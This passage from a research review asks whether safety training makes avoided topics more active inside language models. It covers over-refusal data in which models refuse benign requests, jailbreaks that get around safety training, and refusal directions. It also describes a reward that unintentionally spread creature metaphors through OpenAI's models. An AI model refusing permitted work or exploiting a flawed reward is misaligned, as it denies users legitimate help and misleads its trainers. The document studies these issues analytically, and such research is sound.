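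A model also has no intention that persists from one text to the next, because it computes its activations afresh each time. When it processes a recipe, the avoided topic can become active only if the weights produce it from the recipe's words. Wegner's rebound occurs after a person stops trying to suppress a thought, and nothing similar happens in a model whose weights stay the same.

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers could come closer to having a monitor. If training has taught it to check each request against a list of forbidden topics, it might write "this has nothing to do with weapons" when asked for a stew recipe. The word "weapons" would then be in the text and affect every later token, much as a suppression instruction does. In that case, training would make the topic active by leading the model to mention it, and the research on naming would apply.

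### Can a penalty teach a model what it penalises?

Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether a model can learn something from examples that only ever punish it. The model was Pythia-160M, which is very small, and the material was a set of 2,560 random passwords, each 16 tokens long. The training had three stages:

1. The model learned to write random passwords made from 26 possible tokens.
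2. DPO penalised the 2,560 passwords whenever they followed the word "regular", so the model learned to make them extremely unlikely there.
3. Fine-tuning taught the model to produce 95% of those passwords after the word "reverse", while DPO continued to penalise passwords after "regular".

The remaining 5% had appeared only as rejected answers. After "reverse", the model still gave their tokens an average probability of about 4.3%, which is 13% above the 3.8% expected by chance. The model must have stored these passwords to avoid them, and then used that knowledge in another context.

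The experiment confirms that a penalty can teach a model what it forbids, but the conditions strongly favoured this result. The effect required the two different prefixes and freezing half the network during the second stage. It appeared in only some of the models tested, and Roger measured it at its peak. The third stage also taught the model that "reverse" calls for penalised passwords, which ordinary avoidance training does not do. The passwords were new to the model, whereas a base model has already been trained on a great deal of text about weapons. The experiment therefore gives more reason to worry about training a model to avoid a leaked password or an unknown security flaw than a familiar topic.

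### The Waluigi effect

Nardo argues in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) that training a model to have a desirable trait makes the opposite trait easier to evoke. The effect is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. In Nardo's view, a model is a mixture of the characters who might be producing the text, and training favours some of them.

Nardo argues that rules tend to appear where people break them. If a forum bans discussion of pink elephants, a reader will expect its users to discuss pink elephants, and a model trained on internet text should learn to expect the same. Nardo also argues that specifying a complex character takes a lot of information but reversing one takes very little, so once training has produced a polite and honest assistant, a few changes are enough to produce a rude and dishonest one. Stories also tend to pair heroes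 with villains who have the opposite traits.

The pink elephant argument is about rules that a model reads, so it applies more naturally to a suppression instruction than to avoidance training. The complexity argument does apply to training, but *Thoughts on the waluigi effect* (2023) makes what seems to be the best objection to it. A model that has learned from human writing already knows what "kind" and "unkind" mean, so training it to be kind should not make unkindness any easier to evoke. The post accepts that the effect might still hold for more elaborate characters. The objection is stronger for topics, since a base model can already access a concept such as weapons. The complexity argument therefore requires evidence that training brings the opposite behaviour closer than it was before, not just that the two behaviours are close.

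Nardo also conjectured that a chatbot would eventually turn into its Waluigi, because a villain can pretend to be polite but a polite character would never be rude. A commenter replied with an example in which Luigi always says A, Waluigi says A or B with equal probability, and the two are equally likely at first. Every A then doubles the odds in favour of Luigi, and the chance of ever seeing a B is only 50%. Others pointed out that this changes if the model has a limited memory. If its memory holds only the last ten letters, the probability of Waluigi never falls below 1 in 1,025, so a B will eventually appear. Nardo later conceded that the change is not inevitable, since a chatbot might get stuck in some other state, such as repeating one word forever.

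Nardo's evidence included rude conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. But Roger observes that jailbreaks usually produce content the model could already have generated before its safety training. They show that users can get around the training, not that the training made the content easier to reach. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) offers a mathematical account of how the effect could arise, but showing that a mechanism is possible does not test whether the effect occurs.

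In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They gave some of them extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. When asked to choose between a good and a bad action, models trained without the extra documents chose the bad one 45% of the time. Documents about well-behaved systems reduced this to 9%, and documents about badly behaved ones raised it to 51%. On questions with no matching documents, the good examples still cut the rate from 40% to 6%, while the bad examples made no difference.

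The documents about good behaviour also explained why the AI had rejected the bad option, so the models read about both. The models then made far fewer bad choices, whereas one might have expected more if describing a trait mainly made its opposite more accessible. After the usual further training, even the model given extra examples of bad behaviour made bad choices less often than the model without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early familiarity with bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

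These results count against a simple Waluigi effect, but they measure which action a model takes by default, while Nardo's claim is about how easily someone can elicit the opposite of the trained behaviour. A direct test would compare the same model before and after training, using a fixed set of prompts designed in advance to elicit the unwanted behaviour, and measure how well they work each time.

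## What do measurements inside models show about safety training and harmful concepts?

Some researchers have compared models' activations before and after safety training. Most measured harmfulness in general, which the refused topics share, rather than a single topic such as weapons. Interpreting their results requires distinguishing whether a request is harmful from whether the model is about to refuse it, because the two usually occur together.

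### The refusal direction

The usual starting point is a method from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They gave aligned models harmful and harmless requests, recorded the activations, and subtracted one average from the other:

*r* = average(*h* | harmful requests) − average(*h* | harmless requests).

This gives one candidate direction for each layer and token position, and the researchers keep the one with the strongest effect on refusal, *r*. When Arditi and colleagues added *r* to a model's activations, the model refused harmless requests. They also found that refusals of harmful requests depended on *r*, and concluded that this single direction controls refusal.

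The direction *r* could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Harmful requests lie far along it, but the model also regularly refuses those requests and answers the harmless ones, so the subtraction doesn't separate harm from refusal. A stronger representation of harm would support the suspicion that avoidance training backfires, while a stronger representation of refusal would only show that the training worked.

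Describing refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, although those for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest. Adding any of them to the model's activations had much the same effect on behaviour, which the paper attributes to a core of features that all refusals share. Other features are specific to particular kinds of refusal and affect the style of the answer.

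### Harm and refusal come apart

Separating harm from refusal requires harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both and read the model's activations at two positions. The first was the last token of the request. The second was the last token of the chat template, a fixed series of tokens around the request that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The model computes the first word of its answer at this second position.

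At the end of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. This held even for harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. A few tokens later, at the end of the template, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harm direction from the activations at the end of the request. In Llama 2, this direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have different effects. They asked the model whether a user's request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No".

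| Request | Normal answer | With the harm direction added | With the harm direction reversed | With the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly | – | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | – | No | No |

As the last column shows, adding the refusal direction produced "No" for both the cake and the bomb. If the direction represented harm, adding it should have moved the answer about the cake towards "Certainly" and left the answer about the bomb unchanged. The result suggests that the direction promotes words that models use to refuse, whatever those words mean in context. In an online discussion of the work, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not really refusing. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting refusal words.

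A model can therefore become much more inclined to refuse without representing harm any more strongly. It can also refuse a harmless request that it represents as harmless, so a refusal doesn't show that the concept of harm was active. The harm direction differed more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did, so it probably carries some information about the topic. These results concern whether a concept can be decoded and, in the tests that added a direction, what happens when it is active. But Zhao and colleagues studied only aligned models, so their results can't show what training changed.

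### Before and after training

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison so far. It covers 18 pairs of base and aligned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 1 billion to 27 billion weights.

Weng and colleagues fitted probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, with separate probes for the changes that each layer's attention heads and feed-forward network make to the activations. They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

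Harm was already clearly decodable in the base models. After training, the AUROC averaged over the layers did not systematically increase for either the attention heads or the feed-forward networks, and for the latter it tended to fall.

Refusal changed much more. To measure it, Weng and colleagues converted the activations at each point in the network into logits, as if that were the final layer, and compared two sets of words:

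refusal score = log Σ exp(logits of refusal words) − log Σ exp(logits of compliance words).

If a feed-forward network raises this score, it pushes the model towards refusal. Some networks might push that way on every request, so the researchers subtracted the average push on harmless requests from the average push on harmful ones. This difference, summed over the layers, rose after training in all 18 pairs for the feed-forward networks and in 12 for the attention heads.

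They also compared the aligned models' push towards refusal words with their push towards 16 matched sets of other words, to check that the models were not simply pushing harder towards all words. A ratio of 1 between the two means no preference for refusal.

| | Base models | Aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for refusal words, feed-forward networks | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Preference for refusal words, attention heads | 0.77 | 1.63 |
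| Share of the feed-forward push towards refusal that comes from the last quarter of the layers | 23% | 64% |

The base models could already distinguish harmful requests, and training made the later layers respond to them with refusal words. This is the best evidence against the claim that avoidance training strengthens the concept being avoided. If the models' ability to recognize harm had needed much improvement, probes should have detected harm more accurately after training.

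The researchers measured the aligned models at the end of the chat template and the base models at the end of a plain request, which could have skewed the comparison. They repeated it in six pairs with the same input and position, and the increase in the feed-forward push remained.

A more serious limitation is that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width. If their averages are four standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.998. If training doubles that distance, the AUROC rises to almost exactly 1, which would be easy to miss. So the concept of harm could become considerably more active on harmful requests while remaining about equally decodable. Weng and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence about decodability but weaker evidence about activity.

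The same study examined six models that write out their reasoning before answering. Probes could detect harm at every sampled point in the reasoning, though less well in the middle than at the start or end. The push towards refusal stayed weak during the reasoning and jumped when the answer began. The probe results don't show that training keeps harm active during reasoning, because a model reasoning about a harmful request has the harmful topic in its text anyway.

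### A new refusal direction and an old sense of truth

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) extracted a refusal direction from each of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning only, and Meta's fully trained Instruct model. They then tested whether adding these directions would make the models refuse harmless requests.

| | Base | Supervised fine-tuning only | Instruct |
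|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless requests refused with the model's own direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless requests refused with the base model's direction added | 59% | 85% | 8% |

The base model already refused about a fifth of harmful requests, so some refusal existed before safety training. But the base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with the other two and almost no effect on the Instruct model. Du and colleagues conclude that training changes the refusal direction. The 85% in the last row fits this conclusion less well, since it suggests that the model still responded to the base model's direction after supervised fine-tuning.

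The comparison may also not separate harm from refusal. The two trained models refused nearly every harmful request, so the subtraction captured both. The base model refused only about one in five, so its "refusal direction" may mostly represent harm. A low similarity would then be unsurprising, because harm and refusal were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2 as well.

The direction for truth, by contrast, hardly changed. Du and colleagues trained a probe on the base model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, then applied it to the Instruct model. On six sets of statements, its accuracy was within four percentage points of that of a probe trained on the Instruct model. The two models also stored facts in nearly the same places. In all these cases, training preserved concepts the base model already had, although safety training does not teach models to avoid truth as it teaches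 them to avoid weapons. These results are about how models represent concepts, not how active those concepts are.

The best before-and-after evidence on activity is older and comes from GPT-2. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* used 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and measured how strongly the sets of weights that promote toxic words responded before and after DPO. DPO cut the average toxicity of the output from 0.453 to 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the toxic weights responded less while the model wrote its next 20 tokens.

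The milder output could explain part of that drop, because a model is less likely to write an insult if it hasn't just written one. A second check avoided this problem by giving the model the same text before and after DPO. The researchers took 295 prompts after which the original model's next word was a particular swear word, and measured that word's probability at each layer. After DPO, the layers raised the probability far less. Toxicity had become less active, the opposite of what we would expect if training had made it more accessible. But GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and all the prompts were likely to lead to toxic text.

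### Harm stays readable when refusals weaken

Aligned models sometimes refuse less after a customer trains them further on harmless data. If representing harm and refusing it were the same thing, the representation should weaken as refusals decline. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested this with 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. The models had 8 to 32 billion weights, and the fine-tuning data came from five harmless datasets.

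The researchers fitted probes for harm to each original aligned model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. This tests whether the fine-tuned versions still represent harm in the same way as the original, whereas newly fitted probes would show only whether the information was still present in some form.

They measured the distance between harmful and harmless requests as well as the AUROC:

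*d*′ = (average score of harmful requests − average score of harmless requests) / standard deviation of the scores within the groups.

Dividing a fine-tuned model's *d*′ by the original model's gives the share of the separation that remains. Cao and colleagues count 84 of the 138 versions as weakened because their compliance rate on harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. They also fitted a control probe for whether a request was longer than average for its group, which is unrelated to harm.

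| Median share of the separation that remained | Refusal weakened | Refusal held |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, last token of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Harm, last token of the template | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Length, last token of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Length, last token of the template | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The frozen probe worked as well as ever at the end of the request, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, models that had become more compliant tended to retain less separation (rank correlation −0.87). The control shows that fine-tuning disturbs this position in general, but separation for harm tracked refusal much more closely than separation for length did.

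But the AUROC at the end of the template stayed at 0.981 or above. A probe could lose more than half of its separation there and still rank nearly every pair of requests correctly, so the worry about Weng and colleagues' measure is more than theoretical.

The most natural interpretation is that a model represents harm while it reads the request, then uses that representation over the next few tokens to decide to refuse. Further training can disrupt the decision to refuse and leave the representation of harm intact. This and the finding that base models already represent harm suggest that safety training mainly teaches a model how to respond to harm and adds little to its ability to recognise it.

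Cao and colleagues' study alone cannot establish this, because it starts from aligned models. Safety training might have strengthened the representation of harm, and 200 steps of fine-tuning might have been too few to reverse that. The study does show that a model's willingness to refuse can fall sharply while harm remains just as decodable, so it is a mistake to infer the strength of a concept from the refusal rate.

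The near-perfect scores are also partly due to the choice of requests, since the harmful and harmless ones came from different collections and probably differed in style. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate even in the original models, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96 for telling harmful requests from ordinary ones. In the weakened models, the probes kept 84% of their separation at the end of the request and 46% at the end of the template. Much more of the separation still remained at the end of the request, but "intact" is a little too strong a word for it.

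*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a Llama 3 model. Fine-tuning on harmless data barely changed the model's position along a harm direction but shifted its position along a compliance direction much more. Harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separate. The result is mainly about one model, so it adds modest support.

### Hazardous words behind a refusal

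*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more alarming finding, that models with equally safe behaviour can differ in how accessible hazardous concepts are inside them. Whether this tests the suspicion that training a model to avoid a topic makes the topic more accessible depends on what the study compared.

The researchers trained two versions of the same Qwen1.5 model. The first learned safe answers to 1,000 prompts. The second learned harmful answers to those prompts and then received the same safety training as the first. Afterwards, both gave harmful answers to well under 1% of 320 test requests. The researchers did this three times at each of three sizes, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights.

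They then measured hazardous concepts in four steps:

1. Each version answered 800 hazardous requests, 100 for each of eight types of harm.
2. At four points in each answer, the researchers used the readout method from *Verbalizable Representations* to list the 20 words that the activations most disposed the model to say.
3. Another model judged whether each word named a concrete harmful goal, or a means to one, that was relevant to the request. It did not know which version the word came from.
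4. The researchers counted the qualifying words and averaged the counts over the four points and a fixed band of middle and later layers.

This measures activity. In one case, a model refused a request while "phishing" appeared in 5 of the 72 lists of 20 words for that request. Human annotators who checked the judge's work agreed that 107 of 110 explicit hazard words were concrete hazards.

The version with earlier harmful training had more hazardous words on average at every size. At four billion weights, the gap averaged 0.106 words per list, or about one extra hazardous word in every nine or ten lists of 20 words, and peaked at 0.255 near the middle of the network. At the other two sizes, the gaps for the eight types of harm averaged about 0.07. In the largest model, the version with earlier harmful training had fewer hazardous words for cyberattacks and for hate and harassment.

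The size of the gap also depends on the readout. In one training run of the model with four billion weights, the gap was 0.121 with a readout fitted to each version, 0.052 with a simpler method, and 0.302 with a single readout fitted to the original model. In the smallest model, the simpler method found no gap. Each version was also read while writing its own answer, so some of the difference could arise if the version with harmful training named the hazard more often in its refusals.

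Even if the gap is real, safety training did not cause it, because both versions had the same safety training. They differed only in that one had also learned 1,000 harmful answers. The study therefore suggests that exposure to harmful content leaves a trace that later safety training does not fully remove. That is a reason to be careful about what a model learns before safety training, but it isn't evidence that safety training makes a topic more accessible.

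The direct test would compare these counts in the original model, before any safety training, and in the version given only safety training. Yang and colleagues do not report this comparison, even in their appendices, although they fitted a readout to the original model and used it on the two trained versions. A fair comparison would also have to give both models the same text, because the original model would write very different answers, and the harmful words in them would raise its count.

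### Models that conceal a word

All of these studies concern broad categories such as harm or toxicity. The guessing-game models of Cywiński and colleagues are closer to this report's question in one respect, because they were trained to avoid saying one particular word.

But the models also needed the secret word to give hints, so its activity may have nothing to do with the ban. The tests also took place during the game, where the word was always relevant, so they don't show whether it was active when the models wrote about something else.

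### Ordinary requests

The relevant question for the stew recipe is whether a concept becomes active when nothing in the request calls for it. Yang and colleagues used only hazardous requests, and the GPT-2 study used only prompts that invited toxic text. The other studies included ordinary harmless requests, but mostly as a baseline for comparison with harmful ones.

That use of a baseline can hide the effect the suspicion predicts. Suppose safety training raised the activity of the concept of harm by the same amount on every request. The distance between harmful and harmless requests would not change, so a probe fitted to the trained model would be as accurate as before. Weng and colleagues' measure of refusal would also miss this increase, because they subtracted the average for harmless requests. Their results count against a stronger contrast between harmful and harmless requests, but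 not against a general increase in activity.

Cao and colleagues' frozen probes can detect a general shift because they measure every request on the original model's scale. At the end of the template, harmful requests moved towards the harmless side when refusals weakened. Harmless requests stayed where they were, and none crossed the original threshold for harm in any of the 138 versions. If safety training had pushed ordinary requests towards the harmful side, one might expect some of them to move back as its effects wore off. This is a weak test, though, because the scale starts from the aligned model and so already includes any shift that safety training caused.

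Du and colleagues measured Llama's outputs on harmless requests by counting refusals. Llama refused 1% of these requests before it was trained to refuse harmful ones and none afterwards, so the training did not make it refuse everyday requests. But they counted an answer as a refusal only if it began with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry", so a complete stew recipe with a stray remark about weapons at the end would have counted as a normal answer.

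None of these studies tested how weak a cue can be and still activate a concept, before and after training. For example, a base model might need the word "gun" to activate the concept of weapons, while an aligned model might need only "knife". Comparing clearly harmful requests with clearly harmless ones would miss such a change, because the change would mainly affect requests in between.

Researchers could test for both kinds of change with existing methods. They could fit a probe for weapons to a base model, then apply the frozen probe to both that model and its aligned version as they process the same recipes, some of which mention knives. The truth probe's success suggests that a probe fitted to a base model can also work on its aligned version. A second probe, for an unrelated topic such as cheese, would show how much the readings drift for reasons unrelated to avoidance. This control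 is necessary because Cao and colleagues' length probe lost 28% of its separation at the end of the template, even in models that continued to refuse.

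## Do safety-trained models bring up forbidden topics where they do not belong?

A model can respond to an ordinary request by refusing it as if it involved a forbidden topic (a false alarm), or by answering it but adding a remark about the topic (a spurious mention). Researchers have measured false alarms many times, but there is much less evidence about spurious mentions, which are closer to the suspicion about the stew recipe.

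### Two explanations for the same false alarms

If a model refuses more harmless requests after avoidance training, the training may have made the topic easier to trigger, or it may just have lowered the model's threshold for refusing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, can often distinguish these explanations.

Imagine that a model scores each request for how harmful it seems and refuses any that score above 2. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, and the scores in each group form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model raises a false alarm on the 2.3% of harmless requests that score more than two standard deviations above their group's average. It misses the 15.9% of harmful requests that score at least one standard deviation below their group's average.

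| | False alarms | Misses | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar at 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Bar lowered to 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 3 | −0.5 |
| Bar at 2, harmless requests moved up to 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 2 | 0 |

False alarms increase sevenfold both when the bar is lowered and when harmless requests register as more harmful than before. Only the second change, shown in the last row, is what greater accessibility would mean here. The two can be distinguished by counting misses, which become rarer when the bar is lowered but stay the same when only the harmless requests shift.

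Nobody can observe such scores directly, so researchers work backwards from the refusal rates. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The model refuses a share *H* of harmful requests and a share *F* of harmless ones. The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so *z*(0.841) is 1 and *z*(0.023) is about −2. The separation, *d*′, is the distance between the two groups of requests, and *c* is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between them. A lower *c* means the model refuses more requests, both harmful and harmless.

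This method cannot distinguish a general increase in a concept's activity from a greater willingness to refuse. Only measurements inside the model could do that. If training made all requests seem more harmful, harmless ones might move up to 1 and harmful ones to 4. With the bar still at 2, the model would produce 15.9% false alarms and 2.3% misses, the same rates as if the bar had dropped.

A fall in *d*′ doesn't prove that a concept has changed either. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their further-trained versions whether texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and further training lowered the *d*′ of the answers by another 0.34 on average. On a different task, judging whether negated statements were true, training corrected the answers of several base models that had represented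 the truth without using it. So training can change how well a model's behaviour separates two groups by changing how the model uses what it already represents. Laubrock did not study refusals, but the same could happen with them.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

XSTest, a 2023 set of safe requests that sound alarming, was long the usual test of over-refusal, but it is now nearly useless for comparing leading models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, screened six commercial models, which refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest requests. They refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the requests in FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless requests. Models now rarely refuse the easy cases, but they still often refuse harmless requests designed to provoke a refusal.

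Some refusals come from a separate classifier rather than the model itself. On OR-Bench-Hard, another hard set, a classifier blocked 17.4% of harmless requests to Claude Opus 5, while the model refused only 6.2%. Users may find it hard to tell which of the two blocked a request. The blog post *What is reasoning*, for example, describes a failed attempt to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 terra check the post's spelling, and blames safety filters.

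False-alarm rates also vary widely by model, from 0.26% to 40.7% across the 21 models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026). These rates were almost uncorrelated with the rates at which the models complied with harmful requests (*r* = −0.03). If the models differed only in how readily they refuse, those with more false alarms would have complied with fewer harmful requests. Airavata, the model with the most false alarms, still complied with 11.7% of harmful requests. So some models are worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, although several complied with almost no harmful requests, which leaves little room for a correlation to appear.

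Some of the highest refusal rates on benign prompts come from biology. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of benign biology prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%, while models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon refused less than 1% of all prompts in the test. Each model received only 12 benign prompts, five times each, so the exact percentages mean little. The overall rates imply that both Claude models refused all of the more sensitive prompts. Because they answered none of those, the results cannot show whether the models misclassify ordinary biology as dangerous or have a very low threshold for refusing anything in the subject, which Anthropic may well have intended.

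### What moves the bar

A few studies have changed something about a model's situation and measured its refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with different instructions in the prompt. The average *c* was 0.30 when the instructions stressed refusing and 0.55 when they stressed answering, and the difference had the same direction in every model. More explicit instructions also lowered *c*, from 0.51 to 0.36, without reliably changing *d*′. So a prompt can make a model refuse more harmless requests without making it worse at telling them from harmful ones. Training might work differently from instructions, though.

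An irrelevant image can also move the bar. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to written requests that never mentioned one. They tested 17 open models that accept images, some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. The blank image clearly shifted the bar in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. In Qwen3-VL-2B, refusals of harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1%, and refusals of harmful ones rose from 90.1% to 96.8%. By the formulas above, the bar dropped by 0.73 and the separation shrank by about 0.33.

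In most settings the image came after the request. These models process their input from left to right, so the activations at the request's tokens, including any that represented harm, were the same with and without the image. Yet adding the image made the models refuse far more or far fewer requests. In one model, Zhang and colleagues took the change that the image made to the activations and added it to requests without an image, which produced 21 more refusals per 100 requests. A random change of the same size did not. This is good evidence that false alarms can become more common without a change in how the model represents harm.

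The most useful study of avoidance training itself is *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), because it measured the same models before and after the training. Some models can answer a question about a picture by marking a point or drawing a box on it, which researchers call grounding. A model that refuses in words to say which object would injure a passer-by may still draw a box around that object. Shayegani and colleagues fine-tuned two models on refusals of such requests, mixed with many harmless requests and ordinary answers. Refusals of harmful grounding requests rose by 76 to 90 percentage points on average, and refusals of harmless requests rose by 2.3 to 3.5 points.

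A lower threshold for refusing cannot explain how Qwen3-VL-8B changed on the requests involving direct harm. After training, its refusal rate rose from 9.7% to 96.5% on harmful grounding requests, but only from 1.0% to 3.7% on harmless ones. The separation between the two kinds of request therefore grew from about 1.0 to 3.6 standard deviations (d′). If training had only lowered the threshold until the model refused 96.5% of harmful requests, it would also have refused about 78% of the harmless ones.

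Results were worse than the average on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests not used in the training. False alarms there rose from 15.3% to 24.7% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 2.3% to 13.0% in the other model. So the training did affect requests it was not meant for, though much less than other methods have. Shayegani and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a different safety dataset raised a related model's false alarms on MOSSBench from 21% to 95%.

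The results depended heavily on the harmless training examples. When the researchers left out the ones meant to prevent over-refusal, Qwen3-VL-8B refused every harmless grounding request in one of the control sets. The wording of the refusals may matter too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports fewer false alarms from models trained only on the reasons for refusing than from models trained on full refusals, which include stock phrases like "I'm sorry, but I cannot". The paper concludes that stock phrases teach a model to react to superficial cues, which agrees with the earlier finding that models refuse the harmless remnants of harmful requests.

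### What is active during a false alarm

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that models can refuse requests that they represent as harmless. This suggests that some false alarms don't come from an oversensitive concept of harm, since that concept should be active if it caused them. The researchers then built a filter from the model's own representation of harm, and it was particularly good at recognising harmless requests that the model would refuse.

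Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks that contained alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" In the middle layers, the activations grouped by task, and the requests that the model wrongly refused stayed in their task's group instead of joining the harmful requests. The direction from answered to wrongly refused requests overlapped only partly with the direction for refusing harmful ones (cosine similarity 0.41). Removing the harmful-refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% but had a smaller effect on wrong refusals, so wrong refusals seem to depend partly on something else. However, this result comes from one model, and the harmful requests differed from the others in wording as well as in harm.

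However, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ProSafePrune* that models do represent wrongly refused requests as harmful. They trained probes on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests, then applied them to harmless requests containing alarming words, such as how to "kill the lights". In both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the probes gave high readings for harm in the early layers, which fell in the middle layers as the models processed the whole sentence. The readings rose again in the later layers of Llama 2 but stayed low in Llama 3. Llama 2 also wrongly refused 38.5% of the requests in one test set, compared with 10.5% for Llama 3.

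Chen and colleagues then removed the parts of the weights that pushed these requests towards harm. Afterwards, Llama 2 answered 73% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench, up from 11%, and still refused 98.5% of the requests in a standard set of harmful requests. This shows that the removed parts helped to cause the refusals of harmless requests.

The probe may have detected refusal rather than harm, because it was trained on clearly harmful requests, nearly all of which Llama 2 refuses, and clearly harmless ones, nearly all of which it answers. Weng and colleagues also found that most of the push towards refusal words in aligned models occurs in the later layers. Chen and colleagues attribute the high readings to excessive safety training, but they compare Llama 2 with Llama 3, two aligned models that differ in much more than their safety training. They do not compare one model before and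 after that training.

Shayegani and colleagues compared activations before and after fine-tuning. Harmful requests had moved towards the region of refused requests afterwards, while harmless controls had stayed near a reference group of harmless prompts. But they fitted the maps of these activations separately for each version of the model, so a shift that affected all harmless requests alike might not have shown up.

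The evidence suggests that in many false alarms, the model is primed to refuse but represents little or no harm in the request. An overactive concept of harm may also contribute in some models, particularly Llama 2, but nobody has yet shown that avoidance training causes that overactivity.

### Where the goblins came from

The best-documented case of models bringing up a topic where it does not belong is unrelated to safety. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

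After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar with them, and OpenAI began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include those words in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem especially alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became even more common.

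Most of the mentions of goblins came from Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT at the time, whose prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI had also used a reward during reinforcement learning to encourage the Nerdy style, and this reward unintentionally favored mentions of goblins and other creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same task without them.

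OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit did not stay there. As mentions increased with the Nerdy prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI describes a loop that could spread the habit further. The model learns to produce creature metaphors because they score well, some of its answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on those examples produces even more creatures. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 turned up many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

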